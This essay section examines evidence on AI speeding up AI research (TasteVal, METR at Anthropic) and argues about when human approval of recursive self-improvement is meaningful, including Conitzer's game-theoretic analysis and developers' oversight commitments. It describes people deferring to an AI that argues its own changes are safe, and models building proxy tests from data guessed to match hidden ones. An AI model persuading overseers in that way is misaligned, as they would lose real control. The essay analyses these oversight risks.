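The best evidence that AI can take over part of a researcher's judgment comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. Each of its eight tasks posed a problem in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested could only describe experiments. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it on a single graphics chip and reported the results.

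At least two human experts attempted each task with the same coding model and the same limit of 40 hours of computing. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt at each task and calculated

compute multiplier = computing hours the expert needed / computing hours the model needed,

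with both measured at the final score of whichever did worse. If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent range from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run, including salary. Since December 2025, the multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only about every 14.6 months and has shown no sign of accelerating.

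The range is wide partly because the results varied greatly between tasks. The overall multiplier is a geometric mean, so a model that was ten times as efficient as the expert on one task and half as efficient on another would average √(10 × 0.5), or about 2.2. Still, Opus 5.5 beat a demanding baseline, the best of several experts.

This doesn't refute Weston and Foerster, because the experts were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. TasteVal compares a model and a person who each work alone apart from coding help, and it doesn't test a team in which they share the judgment. There are hints that such a team could do well. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress.

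People didn't have an obvious advantage in originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify the experts' submissions and 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found no component that was new to the literature in either group. Most of the experts' submissions combined existing methods, and 8 percent modified one.

Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to study the pace of its research, with access to internal data and interviews. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, and the blogger thezvi quotes its findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not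 have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

METR roughly estimated that AI accounted for 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace doubled and that estimate is right, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its former pace without AI's help. Employees gave much higher estimates of their own gains, averaging about 12 times with the most capable internal model. METR gave these little weight because they came from informal polls and because one person's speed-up doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

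AI helped mainly as an assistant and made few fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that this would soon change. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

METR's findings therefore support half of the argument for co-improvement. People make faster progress with current AI than they did with weaker AI, but there was no autonomous laboratory to compare them with. Outsiders also can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the cuts by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

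As AI speeds up the rest of the work, waiting for people takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose each round of a research project has eight days of work by agents and two days for people to decide what to try next. If better models cut the eight days to two, people's decisions take up half of each four-day round. Removing people would then double the number of rounds in the same time, but it would speed up the research only if the share of useful rounds fell by less than half.

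That share depends partly on whether the system can identify good results. Both TasteVal and METR's assessment focus on work with clear measures of success. In TasteVal, scoring usually took less than ten minutes, and the researcher could check its score throughout. METR's main index also consists of easily verified tasks, and METR says this may exaggerate the real acceleration.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested what happens without a clear measure by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance. The human experts used for comparison had been able to see their scores, so the test doesn't show that people would have coped better. The models built their own tests instead, and Opus 5.0 often based these on public data chosen as a likely match for the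 hidden cases.

TasteVal also gave every researcher a problem to solve, so it didn't test whether models can choose worthwhile problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, in the company's own work, people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method, and that Claude still has large weaknesses in choosing goals. Those weaknesses may shrink as models improve, but being good at choosing research goals would not give a model the right to choose them for everyone else.

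### What makes approval meaningful

Human involvement can make a loop safer only if reviewers understand what they are approving and can refuse it. If a reviewer notices 60 percent of harmful changes but approves half of those anyway to meet a deadline, she stops only 30 percent of harmful changes. Approval can also become routine, as the study of code reviewers suggested, and then even reviewers with the skill and authority to reject a change may not use them.

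In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) examines this problem for recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better one. He imagines AI doing all the work while people only approve the steps. They might gradually lose track of what is happening but let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail after a computer has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges defer to a fairly simple program on a familiar question, people are unlikely to challenge a far more capable system on an unfamiliar one.

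How much people could understand depends on what the process produces. Conitzer considers three possible outcomes:

- AI much like today's, but far better at tasks such as hacking and proving theorems.
- AI that acts widely in the physical world, for example by running robot factories, but still reasons in terms people can follow.
- AI that thinks in concepts people can't grasp. Asking for our approval would then be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

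Conitzer doesn't know which outcome is most likely, and doubts that many people have thought carefully about it. In October 2026, at an event run by the nonprofit FAR.AI, he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The others' suggestions ranged from fixing security holes to gaining a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI with what is good for humanity. Conitzer thinks their conditions differed so much because they were picturing different outcomes.

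AI could help with the checking, and some researchers hope to automate AI safety work. Conitzer agrees that AI should help, but thinks full automation would only move the problem. If people build an AI to do safety research and then withdraw, building it is their last safety work, and everything afterwards depends on whether they got it right.

Weston and Foerster's proposal is a possible answer, since they want collaboration to increase people's understanding as well as AI's abilities. Reviewers who helped design an experiment should understand its result better than reviewers who only receive a finished report. But nobody has shown that collaboration would let people keep up with rapidly improving models. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's agents already do three days of work for each day its human researchers do. If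 checking one day of an agent's work takes two hours, checking three takes six, which leaves little time for anything else.

A company could test its reviewers' understanding by asking them to predict what a change will do before they see the result. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models a similar test with 1,173 experiments from TasteVal. The models closed about half the gap between a naive guess, which repeated the previous score, and the most accurate forecast that random variation might allow. If reviewers did no better, they would be partly guessing when they approved an untested change, and would need to look at the results as well.

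### When rivals might go first

A company may remove people from the loop because it expects its rivals to do so. Conitzer analyses a simple version of this choice, in which two parties each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A party that starts gains 1, and each process started causes expected damage r to both.

If the risks add up, the result depends on r. When r is below ½, both parties are better off if both start than if neither does. Between ½ and 1, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by starting, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither did. At r = 0.75, for example, each gets −0.5 if both start, instead of 0 if neither does. Above 1, starting is a mistake even for a party that cares only about itself.

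However, if such processes are either all disastrous or all harmless, a second one adds no danger. The table shows one party's payoff in that case when r is 1.5.

| | The other starts | The other doesn't start |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Don't start | −1.5 | 0 |

Here, starting makes sense only if the other party starts too. Two companies that could trust each other to wait would both want to wait, so they would mainly need a way to verify that neither had started. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each would gain by breaking the agreement, so they would need a penalty as well as verification. Conitzer thinks the real situation probably lies between the two cases, and he stresses that nobody knows the size of r.

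### What developers leave to people

Leading developers say people should keep control when AI helps build its successors. Their public commitments are more specific about testing and oversight than about which decisions AI may never make.

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, sets the goal of building an automated AI researcher while "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop". In the same post, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, the company says that fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. It also says that whether to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices", which implies that the decision doesn't belong to the company alone. Unlike a bad refund policy, which mostly costs the online shop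 that sets it, a dangerous AI system would also put the public at risk.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes how the company confines models during research, tests and monitors them when its staff use them, and guards against misuse after release. These safeguards would give people control over the research itself only if someone could stop a project when a test or monitor revealed a problem.

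Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since revised, gave senior executives, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust a chance to veto major advances in capability, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But thezvi points out that the company could change the policy whenever it liked.

Anthropic has also given six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. This should help outsiders understand what is happening, but the right to inspect and publish doesn't let METR stop a project.

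OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has argued that development should go only as fast as confidence in its safety allows. He also thinks voluntary commitments may have to become mandatory standards, with outside auditors, governments or international bodies involved (Kumari, 2026, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*). The international standards that OpenAI proposed two weeks later could cover human oversight of automated research, but they would not automatically require approval before a company released a model (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*).
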